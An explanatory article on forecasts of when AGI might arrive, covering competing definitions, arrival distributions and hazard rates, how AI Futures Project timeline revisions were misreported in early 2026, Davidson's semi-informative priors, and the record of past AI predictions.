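# When AGI might arrive: forecasts for 2028 to 2035, and how they change when a date passes

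## What a forecast of AGI's arrival states

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that does almost all cognitive work at least as well as people do. Many of the estimates that researchers, AI companies and forecasters made in 2025 and 2026 put its arrival between about 2028 and 2035, while surveys of AI researchers have given later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that estimates had moved earlier over the previous five years in expert surveys, prediction markets and models that project trends in computing power.

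A forecast such as "AGI by 2030" is shorthand for a definition of AGI, a probability, the date of the forecast and, often, a condition such as "if nobody slows development down on purpose". Two people who name the same year can therefore disagree about nearly all of these details, and naming different years doesn't always mean that they hold different views.

### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ in small but important ways. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026), defines AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Their definition requires "most" rather than "almost all", and refers to "economically valuable" work, which may or may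 not include manual work, instead of "cognitive" tasks.

Surveys of AI researchers use two terms instead of AGI, both of which include physical work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could take over every occupation entirely.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and revises them every few months, uses two more terms. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AGI as TED-AI, which is much harder to reach than the level of an ordinary worker.

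In a hypothetical 2029, a company runs a system that writes all of its software and handles contracts, bookkeeping, translation and medical reports about as well as an ordinary professional. The system still trails the best specialists in law and experimental design, and it cannot guide a robot well enough to fit a boiler. The company would rather lose its programmers than the system, so the automated coder has arrived. AGI in the broad sense has also arrived, since the system does almost all cognitive work as well as people. TED-AI has not, because the best lawyers and scientists still outperform the system. HLMI and full automation of labour have not arrived either, because it cannot fit the boiler. Whether the system meets the RAND definition depends on how one measures "most" of the work in an economy. A 2026 forecast of "AGI by 2030" would therefore be right or wrong about this system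 depending on which definition it used.

The wording of a question can change real forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is odd, because a machine able to do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

Some forecasts treated as AGI dates predict something else. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi lists several dates that people confuse: when a system will have certain abilities, when it will have some effect in the physical world, and when the "point of no return" will come, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These dates could be months or years apart.

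### The distribution behind a single date

Careful forecasters spread probability over many years rather than picking one, and assign some to the possibility that AGI never arrives. The result is an arrival distribution. The table shows an invented example of one that someone might write at the start of 2027.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in this year | Chance that it has arrived by the year's end | Yearly chance, if it has not arrived before |
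|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% | 6.0% |
| 2028 | 10% | 16% | 10.6% |
| 2029 | 12% | 28% | 14.3% |
| 2030 | 9% | 37% | 12.5% |
| 2031 | 7% | 44% | 11.1% |
| 2032 | 5% | 49% | 8.9% |
| 2033 | 4% | 53% | 7.8% |
| 2034 | 3% | 56% | 6.4% |
| 2035 | 2% | 58% | 4.5% |
| 2036–2060 | 22% | 80% | |
| After 2060, or never | 20% | | |

The modal year is the single most likely year of arrival, here 2029. A forecaster with these numbers still gives an 88% probability that AGI will arrive in some other year or never. The median date is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, here early in 2033, four years after the mode. The remaining wait is the time from now to the median date, which is a little over six years at the start of 2027.

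The last column gives the yearly chance, which is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived earlier. Statisticians call this the hazard rate. This forecaster gives a 16% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, which leaves 84%, and a 12% chance of arrival during 2029. The yearly chance for 2029 is therefore 12/84, or 14.3%. In general, if p is the chance of arrival in a year and F is the chance of arrival before that year begins, the yearly chance is p/(1 − F).

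The mode and median differ because the distribution is lopsided. None of the probability can fall before today, but it can extend decades into the future. The AI Futures Project gave a further reason when a reader asked about its own distribution. In its model, computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly in later years, which spreads late arrivals over a longer period. An average date is of no use because the distribution includes the possibility that AGI never arrives, which can't be averaged as a date.

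The forecaster in the table gives "AGI by 2030" a 28% chance if "by 2030" means before the year begins and 37% if it means before the year ends. Someone reporting only the modal year could summarise the same forecast as "AGI around 2029", while someone reporting the median would say 2033. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%, which implies a median date no later than 2035 but does not determine the modal year.

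Converting a single probability into a median requires a guess about the shape of the whole probability distribution. In 2018, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Years later, his colleague Eli Lifland estimated that this "maybe means something like 2070 median". A forecast that gives only a year is also imprecise. Lifland plotted a forecast of "2030" as the middle of 2030, which is sensible but could be off by up to half a year in either direction.

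Forecasters use three more terms when they explain their estimates. A base rate is how often comparable events have happened, which serves as a starting estimate. A milestone is an earlier, checkable achievement that forecasters expect on the way to AGI, such as the automated coder. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need.

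### How newspapers misread a forecast in January 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027 and goes on to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. 2027 was the authors' modal year, the one they thought most likely, as they explained in a note added to the page that November. Many readers had taken the title to mean that they expected all this in 2027, but their medians were later. For AGI, Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

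At the end of December 2025 the group released a new model that calculates dates for its milestones from assumptions about factors such as the growth of computing power. News reports followed within days. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint from the Guardian, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* also compared 2027 with the 2030s and 2034, and reported "about a three-year delay".

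These comparisons set an old modal year against a new figure that was not a mode. In the invented table, the forecaster's mode is 2029 and the median is 2033, so a reporter who printed the mode one month and the median the next would announce a four-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland and Kokotajlo identified the new figure as the date the model gives when every parameter is set to its median value, rather than the median of the model's dates. The two can differ. Suppose a model has two stages, each of which takes 1, 2 or 9 years with equal probability. The median of each stage is 2 years, so the run on median parameters gives 4 years in total. But the median total across the nine equally likely combinations is 10 years, because five of them include at least one 9-year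 stage. To get a proper median, the group draws many sets of parameters at random, runs the model on each and takes the middle date.

The articles also mistook the website's default display for Kokotajlo's view. It used Lifland's parameters, and Lifland has long expected AGI later than Kokotajlo does. The display differed from Lifland's own forecast too, because both men adjust the model's output for what they think it leaves out and publish the result as an "all-things-considered" forecast. In January 2026, Lifland's adjusted median for the automated coder was about a year and a half later than the model's.

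Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates back, but by less than these articles suggested. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's went from 2031 to January 2035. Counting from the middle of the earlier year, those are delays of about two and a half and three and a half years. The Independent's figure of three years lies between the two, but the dates it printed for superintelligence, 2027 and 2034, are seven years apart. The forecasts for coding allow a closer comparison. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" had been 2030, and at the turn of 2026 his median for the automated coder was early 2032. The automated coder is a slightly easier milestone, so the delay for the same milestone was somewhat longer than those dates suggest, perhaps two years. The newspapers' dates for coding imply a delay of at least three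 years.

The forecasters were partly to blame, as they acknowledged, because they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new mode. Their complaint that the Guardian made them sound confident of 2027 is weaker than their other complaints, since the reprint mentions that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they said they had written to each of the publications. One replied and denied that anything was wrong.

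### What "2028 to 2035" covers

The commonly used range, 2028 to 2035, roughly covers the medians of several forecasters during 2025 and 2026. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians of January 2026 fall inside it. A range of medians is much narrower than any one forecaster's uncertainty. In the invented table, those eight years hold 52% of the probability, with 6% before them and 42% afterwards or never, so even a forecaster whose median falls within those years may see a nearly even chance that AGI will arrive outside them or never.

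Forecasters disagree about whether AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2035. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that it would arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The survey median for HLMI is 2047, well after that window.

Some forecasters have recently moved their dates towards 2028 or earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" is likely in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In a passage that thezvi quotes, they gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, their version of AGI, would arrive before 2028. At 65%, the median arrival date falls before 2028.

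In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI is developed as fast as technically feasible, and admitted that it had been unclear about this before. If governments paused AI development and AGI came in 2033, the delay alone would not count against the forecast.

Others drew different conclusions from the same months of progress. thezvi agreed with the direction of the update but thought the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the short forecasts more thoroughly. He argues that time horizons measured on tidy benchmark tasks overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. He cites data from inside OpenAI, where the time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of the benchmark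 trend would imply.

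## Base rates: how much past failure tells us

Forecasters who disagree about what current AI systems can do might still agree on a starting estimate that ignores those systems. Researchers have tried to build AGI since the 1950s without success. Other fields have pursued ambitious goals for decades, and a good number eventually reached them. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) used these facts to estimate the yearly chance of AGI. He took the position of someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much time, labour and computing power AI research has used, and that nobody has built AGI.

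A prior is the probability a person holds before considering some evidence. Davidson calls his prior "semi-informative" because it draws on general knowledge of research projects but on nothing about how AI works or how good it is. He defines AGI as software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the human would cost. This demanding definition is closer to TED-AI than to the broader definitions.

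### Four inputs and a rule

The method treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The forecaster chooses four inputs:

- the start time, before which failure says little about the chance of success later
- the definition of a trial, such as one calendar year of research
- the first-trial probability, p, which is the chance the forecaster would have given the first trial before seeing any results
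- the number of virtual successes, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds to p as failures come in.

Virtual successes are pretend observations. A forecaster with p = 1/300 and one virtual success reasons as if 300 trials had already taken place before the real ones began, with one success and 299 failures. After n real failures there is still one success, now among 300 + n observations. The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore

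1/(1/p + n).

With v virtual successes, the formula becomes 1/(1/p + n/v). The forecaster's belief about the unknown chance follows a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the counts of successes and failures. Each real failure adds one to the failure count.

The fewer virtual successes a forecaster assumes, the more each failure lowers the estimate. If a forecaster starts at 1/100 and then sees 100 failures, the chance drops to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/1,100 with 0.1, and 1/110 with ten. Davidson finds the drop to 1/1,100 far too large and the drop to 1/110 too small, and prefers values between 0.5 and one. The examples below use one virtual success.

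AI research is usually dated from a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes 70 failed years by the end of 2026. With p = 1/300, the chance for 2027 is 1/370, or 0.27%. The chance of failure in every year from 2027 to 2035 is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 377/378.

Everything cancels except 369/378, which is 97.6%. That leaves a 2.4% chance of AGI in those nine years.

### Why one half is a bad first guess

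The best-known version of the rule is Pierre-Simon Laplace's, which is much older. He asked how confident an observer should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He started by treating every value of the unknown chance as equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one virtual success and one virtual failure to the record. His rule of succession then gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2). For AGI this means p = 1/2, which gives a chance of 1/72 for 2027 and 9/80, or about 11%, for 2027 to 2035.

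Davidson rejects this starting point because it implies that the people at Dartmouth in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and anyone at the meeting could have known that. The 11% for 2027 to 2035 is based on the same early optimism, reduced only by the record of failure. A forecaster who expected slow progress from the start has a second reason for doubt and would give a lower figure.

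Laplace's rule also gives different answers depending on the length of each trial. With two-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83%, and with one-month trials it is 99%. Davidson avoids this by choosing p to match a judgement about a longer period, such as a 10% chance in the first 20 years. Shorter trials then have a smaller p, which cancels the effect of having more of them.

High values of p create another problem if the forecaster allows that AGI may be impossible. Suppose the initial probability of impossibility is 20%. In calculations for Open Philanthropy, Davidson found that failure up to 2020 raises it to 23% if p is 1/300, but to 67% if p is 1/10. Few people think 64 years without AGI justify a probability as high as 67%. Davidson considered this a strong reason to keep p below 1/20 and a weaker reason to keep it below 1/100.

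### Where the first-trial probability comes from

To choose p, Open Philanthropy's report uses four reference classes, which are groups of cases that resemble the attempt to build AGI in some way.

| Reference class | Evidence or assumption | What it suggests for p | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
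| Developments that transformed work and society | Two such events in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten attempts, of which few should succeed within a decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solve an open one with a chance of about 1/170 a year | About 1/170 | Least |

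The class with the best data is the one least like AGI, and all 11 cases in the most relevant class are successes. Taken at face value, a median of 75 years would imply a p of about 1/76, since with one virtual success the chance of success reaches 50% after 1/p − 1 trials. But the list leaves out fields that failed, and AGI may be harder than most of the goals on it. Davidson's conservative figure of 1/300, which gives a 25% chance of success in the first century, is meant to correct for the missing failures.

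He settled on 1/300 as his central value for p, with a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100. He called all of the arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. His range gives a 0.8% to 5.1% chance of AGI arriving from 2027 to 2035. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research group that studies trends in AI, stresses that the result depends very heavily on the choice of reference classes.

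Reviewers of the report suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and alchemy, hard business problems, and the time between conceiving a technology and achieving it, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson did not work out what these would imply. Alchemy would presumably give a much smaller p, but it is a poor match for AGI, because no serious field is working on alchemy today and most experts think AGI is possible in principle. Davidson's general reply to the objection that his method makes wild events look likely is that such events call for an earlier start, a smaller p and more weight on impossibility.

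A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong made a more basic complaint, that there is no clear "first trial" and the resulting prior is "useless". This complaint is weaker than it seems, because nobody needs to identify the first trial. p represents a judgement about the first 50 or 100 years, and the method amounts to a distribution over how much effort AGI will take. But the reference classes support that judgement only loosely.

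### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI surely has a higher chance of success than one in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore used two other definitions of a trial: a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, and a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power, or compute, anyone has used to develop an AI system.

The percentage form comes from a standard economic model of research. If A is the level of technology and L the number of researchers, the model has

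dA/dt = δLA^φ,

where δ is a constant and φ measures how far past progress helps or hinders further progress. When φ is below 1, as the history of research suggests, each 1% rise in total researcher-years produces the same percentage rise in A. Davidson adds the assumption that each percentage rise in A has the same chance of producing AGI.

To find p for the new trials, he reasoned that the calendar-year estimate already fits a field growing at an ordinary rate, which he put at 4.3% a year, the average for the US research workforce from 1930 to 2014. For AI, which has grown faster, he used 11% a year, in line with the growth in AI papers over the two decades before he wrote. A year of 11% growth contains about 2.5 times as many 1% steps as a year of 4.3% growth, so it counts as about 2.5 ordinary years.

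By this measure, the 64 years to 2020 count as about 159 ordinary years of failure, and the 16 years to 2036 would count as about 40 more. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, compared with 4% on calendar years. The chance rises because the measure multiplies past failures and future opportunities by about 2.5 but leaves the 299 virtual failures unchanged.

Davidson estimated that doubling researcher-years has about the same effect as five doublings of compute. He based this on an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result 44-fold over seven years, while researcher-years roughly doubled. The table converts his central assumptions into ordinary years, with p = 1/300 and a 1956 start throughout.

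| What counts as a trial | Failure up to 2020, in ordinary years | Trials from 2021 to 2036, in ordinary years | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 159 | 40 | 8% |
| 1% more compute, if the largest training run costs $100 million by 2036 | 193 | 37 | 7% |
| 1% more compute, if it costs $100 billion by 2036 | 193 | 69 | 12% |

His final estimate for compute trials was higher, at 15%, because he also averaged in estimates that compare AI training with biology. One is based on the assumption of an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years. Others compare training runs with the computation in all the animal brains of evolutionary history, and count failures only from the point when training runs matched two weeks of a brain's activity. These estimates fit the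 project less well, because someone isolated since 1956 wouldn't know them and they depend on a disputed guess about how much computation a brain performs.

Davidson combined the versions by giving an initial weight of 30% to each definition of a trial and 10% to AGI being impossible, then shifting weight towards the versions under which failure up to 2020 was most likely. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. The low end uses p = 1/1,000 and leaves out compute, while the high end uses p = 1/100 and mostly counts trials from 2000. By 2100 the central estimate reaches only 20%, so this distribution has no median date this century.

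### What another failed year changes

If 2027 passes without AGI, the yearly chance under the year-counting rule with p = 1/300 falls from 1/370 to 1/371, or from 0.2703% to 0.2695%. The median wait grows from 369 years at the end of 2026 to 370 a year later. Even with Laplace's p, the yearly chance falls only from 1/72 to 1/73.

The chance of AGI by a fixed date falls faster because fewer years remain. After a failed 2027, the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 drops from 2.38% to 2.12%, as the window shrinks from nine years to eight. If the window is extended to 2036, so that it still covers nine years, the chance is 2.37%, almost what it was. A shorter window also explains much of a larger drop in the Open Philanthropy report, where the central estimate for AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by 2025. In the year-counting version, the estimate falls from 4.2% to 2.9%,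 nearly all of it because the window is five years shorter.

Seventy years of failure therefore lower the estimated chance of AGI less than people often suppose. The yearly chance falls from 1/300 to 1/370, a drop of less than a fifth. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have done so mainly because they started from the expectation, before any research, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. In its explainer, Epoch AI also treats failure so far as weak evidence for a low chance.

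Past failure does, however, limit how optimistic the forecast can be. If each year since 1956 counts as a trial and the rule includes one virtual success, the chance for 2027 to 2035 can't be much above 11%, whatever the value of p. For the rule to give 50%, 1/p + n must equal 10. A forecaster could get there by assuming that serious attempts began only in 2020 and had a one-in-four chance of succeeding in their first year, but hardly anyone would defend those inputs on the basis of past research projects.

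### How much the start time matters

The case for a later start is that AGI may have been out of reach until computers were powerful enough. One start date in Open Philanthropy's report is 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy hardware comparable with one estimate of the brain's computing power. For an optimist with p = 1/50, starting in 2000 raises the year-counting chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, from 12% to 19%. With p = 1/300, the chance rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because the failures before 2000 had lowered the forecaster's estimate only slightly.

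One could also argue that people have been trying to automate their work since civilisation began. Starting in 5000 BC cuts the chance to about 0.2%, but only if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year in the 2010s. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the central estimate fell only to about 3%. An earlier start has the same effect as a lower p, so most of the disagreement about start dates is about how hard AGI looked in 1956. For example, a forecaster who starts in 5000 BC with p = 1/100 and counts 139 failures before 1956 gets the same forecast as one who starts in 1956 with p = 1/239.

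The assumption of a constant chance per trial looks like a more serious fault, since AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first century fixed. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because less of the probability fell in the early years. These versions assume only that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020. If the forecaster knows that three independent achievements are missing, and that people have worked on each since 1956, even Laplace's generous p gives only 0.8%. The estimate is therefore fairly robust to changes in the rule's structure, but even a little knowledge of what remains to be done can change it greatly.

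### The evidence the method leaves out

The rule ignores what AI systems can do, how fast they improve and what experts expect. Davidson listed this as one of its weaknesses, and in 2021 he thought it made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. He also noted that expert surveys gave higher chances for the coming decades than his method did. He meant the prior as a starting point, to be adjusted for such evidence.

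He also said that a prior of this sort stops being useful when people can measure how much of the distance they have covered and how fast they are moving, as with the number of transistors on a chip. They should then extrapolate instead. Nor do people need a base rate when an event would have clear precursors. They know that a large city on Mars won't appear next year because they would already see signs of it. Epoch AI replied that the fraction of progress towards AGI is hard to quantify, which is still the central problem in 2026. Time horizons are an attempt to measure that progress, and if everyone trusted them, the base rate would hardly matter. Naam's objection that they overstate what AI can do in ordinary work is a reason to keep giving the base rate some weight.

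How much weight the base rate should get depends on how well the direct evidence can distinguish between arrival dates. A prior of 2.4% for 2027 to 2035 means odds of 41 to 1 against. To reach 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 41 times as likely if AGI arrives in those years as if it arrives later or never. If the trials are researcher-years, and these keep growing at 11% a year, the prior is about 4.5% and the required ratio is about 21.

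Some of that ratio is easy to justify. With p = 1/300, half of the probability lies more than 369 years away, and it would be strange to see software that writes working programs and answers questions across most professions so early if AGI were still four centuries away. If present systems persuade a forecaster that AGI will arrive within 50 years, the chance for 2027 to 2035 rises from 2.4% to 20%. Raising it to 50% in the same way would require ruling out every date after about 2045, which is much harder because systems like today's could plausibly precede AGI by ten years or by thirty.

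A forecast for the next year or two requires even stronger evidence. The AI Futures Project's range of 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 has a midpoint of 50%, and reaching 50% from a prior of 1/370 for 2027 takes a likelihood ratio of 369. Specific evidence can be that strong. In one of Open Philanthropy's examples, once a company announces a launch date for its next phone, the base rate for phone launches is no longer worth consulting. To support the short forecasts, the trend in AI capabilities would have to be nearly as informative about a particular year as that announcement.

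## How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Much of the evidence for an early date reaches the public as people's judgements, so the accuracy of past judgements matters. Since the 1950s, AI pioneers and others have predicted when human-level AI would arrive, and every predicted date that has passed was too early. Since about 2021, forecasters have also predicted what AI systems would be able to do within a few years, and progress has mostly been faster than they expected.

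### Dates for human-level AI

The most famous failed forecast came from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list of failed forecasts, dates the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985.

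Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face services. But Simon was writing there about comparative advantage, which means people can keep the jobs where the machines' lead is smallest, even if machines can do every job. He still predicted that machines would be able to do every job, and that prediction failed.

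The mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecast several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would set off an explosion in science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central date moved from about 1979 to 1994, so the expected wait grew from 20 years to 24.

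Another well-known forecast may be a journalist's invention. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, also a founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. A colleague who had spent time with the reporter, Brad Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. But Minsky did make an optimistic forecast in his own 1967 book, where he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

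Other researchers were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, and Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI papers gave no dates at all. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The first two groups were wrong, but the third, which people rarely quote, may still be right.

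The dates in two well-known forecasts have not yet passed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions, listed this claim as "on track". A computer could pass the test without being AGI in the sense used here. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has for years given AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, so its arrival in 2031 would be little evidence against his forecast.

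### Always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first systematic study of predicted dates for human-level AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave such a date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median answer if several experts had replied. If a prediction was for AI slightly weaker or much stronger than human level, he used its date unchanged.

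Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which appeared in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They found this unsurprising, because people develop good judgement when they learn quickly whether they were right, and nobody forecasting AGI had ever had such feedback. They also tested and rejected a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

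The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Kurzweil and Good therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there had been an error, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown by the predictor's occupation. The table combines this breakdown with median dates from *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a re-analysis by AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasts.

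| Predictor | Share of predictions 10–25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups clearly differ, although they are small, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000. AGI researchers may have chosen their field because they already thought AGI was close, so their early dates do not mean that they know more.

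AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results and statements that weren't about general AI, and adding some missing predictions, which left 65. In the cleaned data, people placed AGI about equally far ahead before and after 2000. Only the six predictions from before 1980 stood out, because all of them were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so 1.6% of the time.

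Even the cleaned collection is a poor sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of it came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who made public statements also gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people did in surveys, presumably because people who expect a long wait have less reason to announce a prediction.

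Any count of failed dates is also one-sided, because until AGI arrives, a date can only fail by being too early. A 1970 prediction that AGI would take 200 years may turn out to be far more wrong than Minsky's, but nobody can know that yet. Armstrong and Sotala thought it telling that the 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 resembled the rest. But only fairly short-range predictions could have failed by then, and half the dates in their data are 2030 or later.

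The cluster also fits some current forecasts better than others. The 2023 survey median for HLMI, 2047, was 24 years ahead, just inside the range that Armstrong and Sotala found common. Hassabis's date of 2028 or 2029 was two or three years ahead when he gave it. A habit of choosing dates far enough away to avoid embarrassment can't explain a forecast that will be tested so soon, although other biases might.

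### What forecasters expected AI to do by now

Short-term forecasts give people the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute described a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Experts in the tournament expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

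Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030, scored a wider set of forecasts in October 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) draws partly on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks experts, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in predicting world events) and members of the public about AI. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so the table includes his own forecasts.

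| Measure | Forecast | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems with checkable answers | Todd, more optimistic than most: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026; experts, superforecasters and the public: lower on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
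| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026; Todd's forecast seemed on track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of frontier AI companies | Todd: $225 billion at the end of 2026 | Still open, perhaps too high |
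| AI solves a famous unsolved maths problem | AI researchers, December 2024: median about 2054; Todd: 7% by the end of 2027 | OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters, including Todd: none by now | None |

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts did somewhat better, and that only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. The most striking miss was in mathematics. OpenAI claims to have solved the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof. If it holds up, the median date given by more than a thousand AI researchers was 28 years too late. LEAP's experts came closer.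 *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives their median forecast as a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is 4% a year, so a solution within the first year would still have been a surprise.

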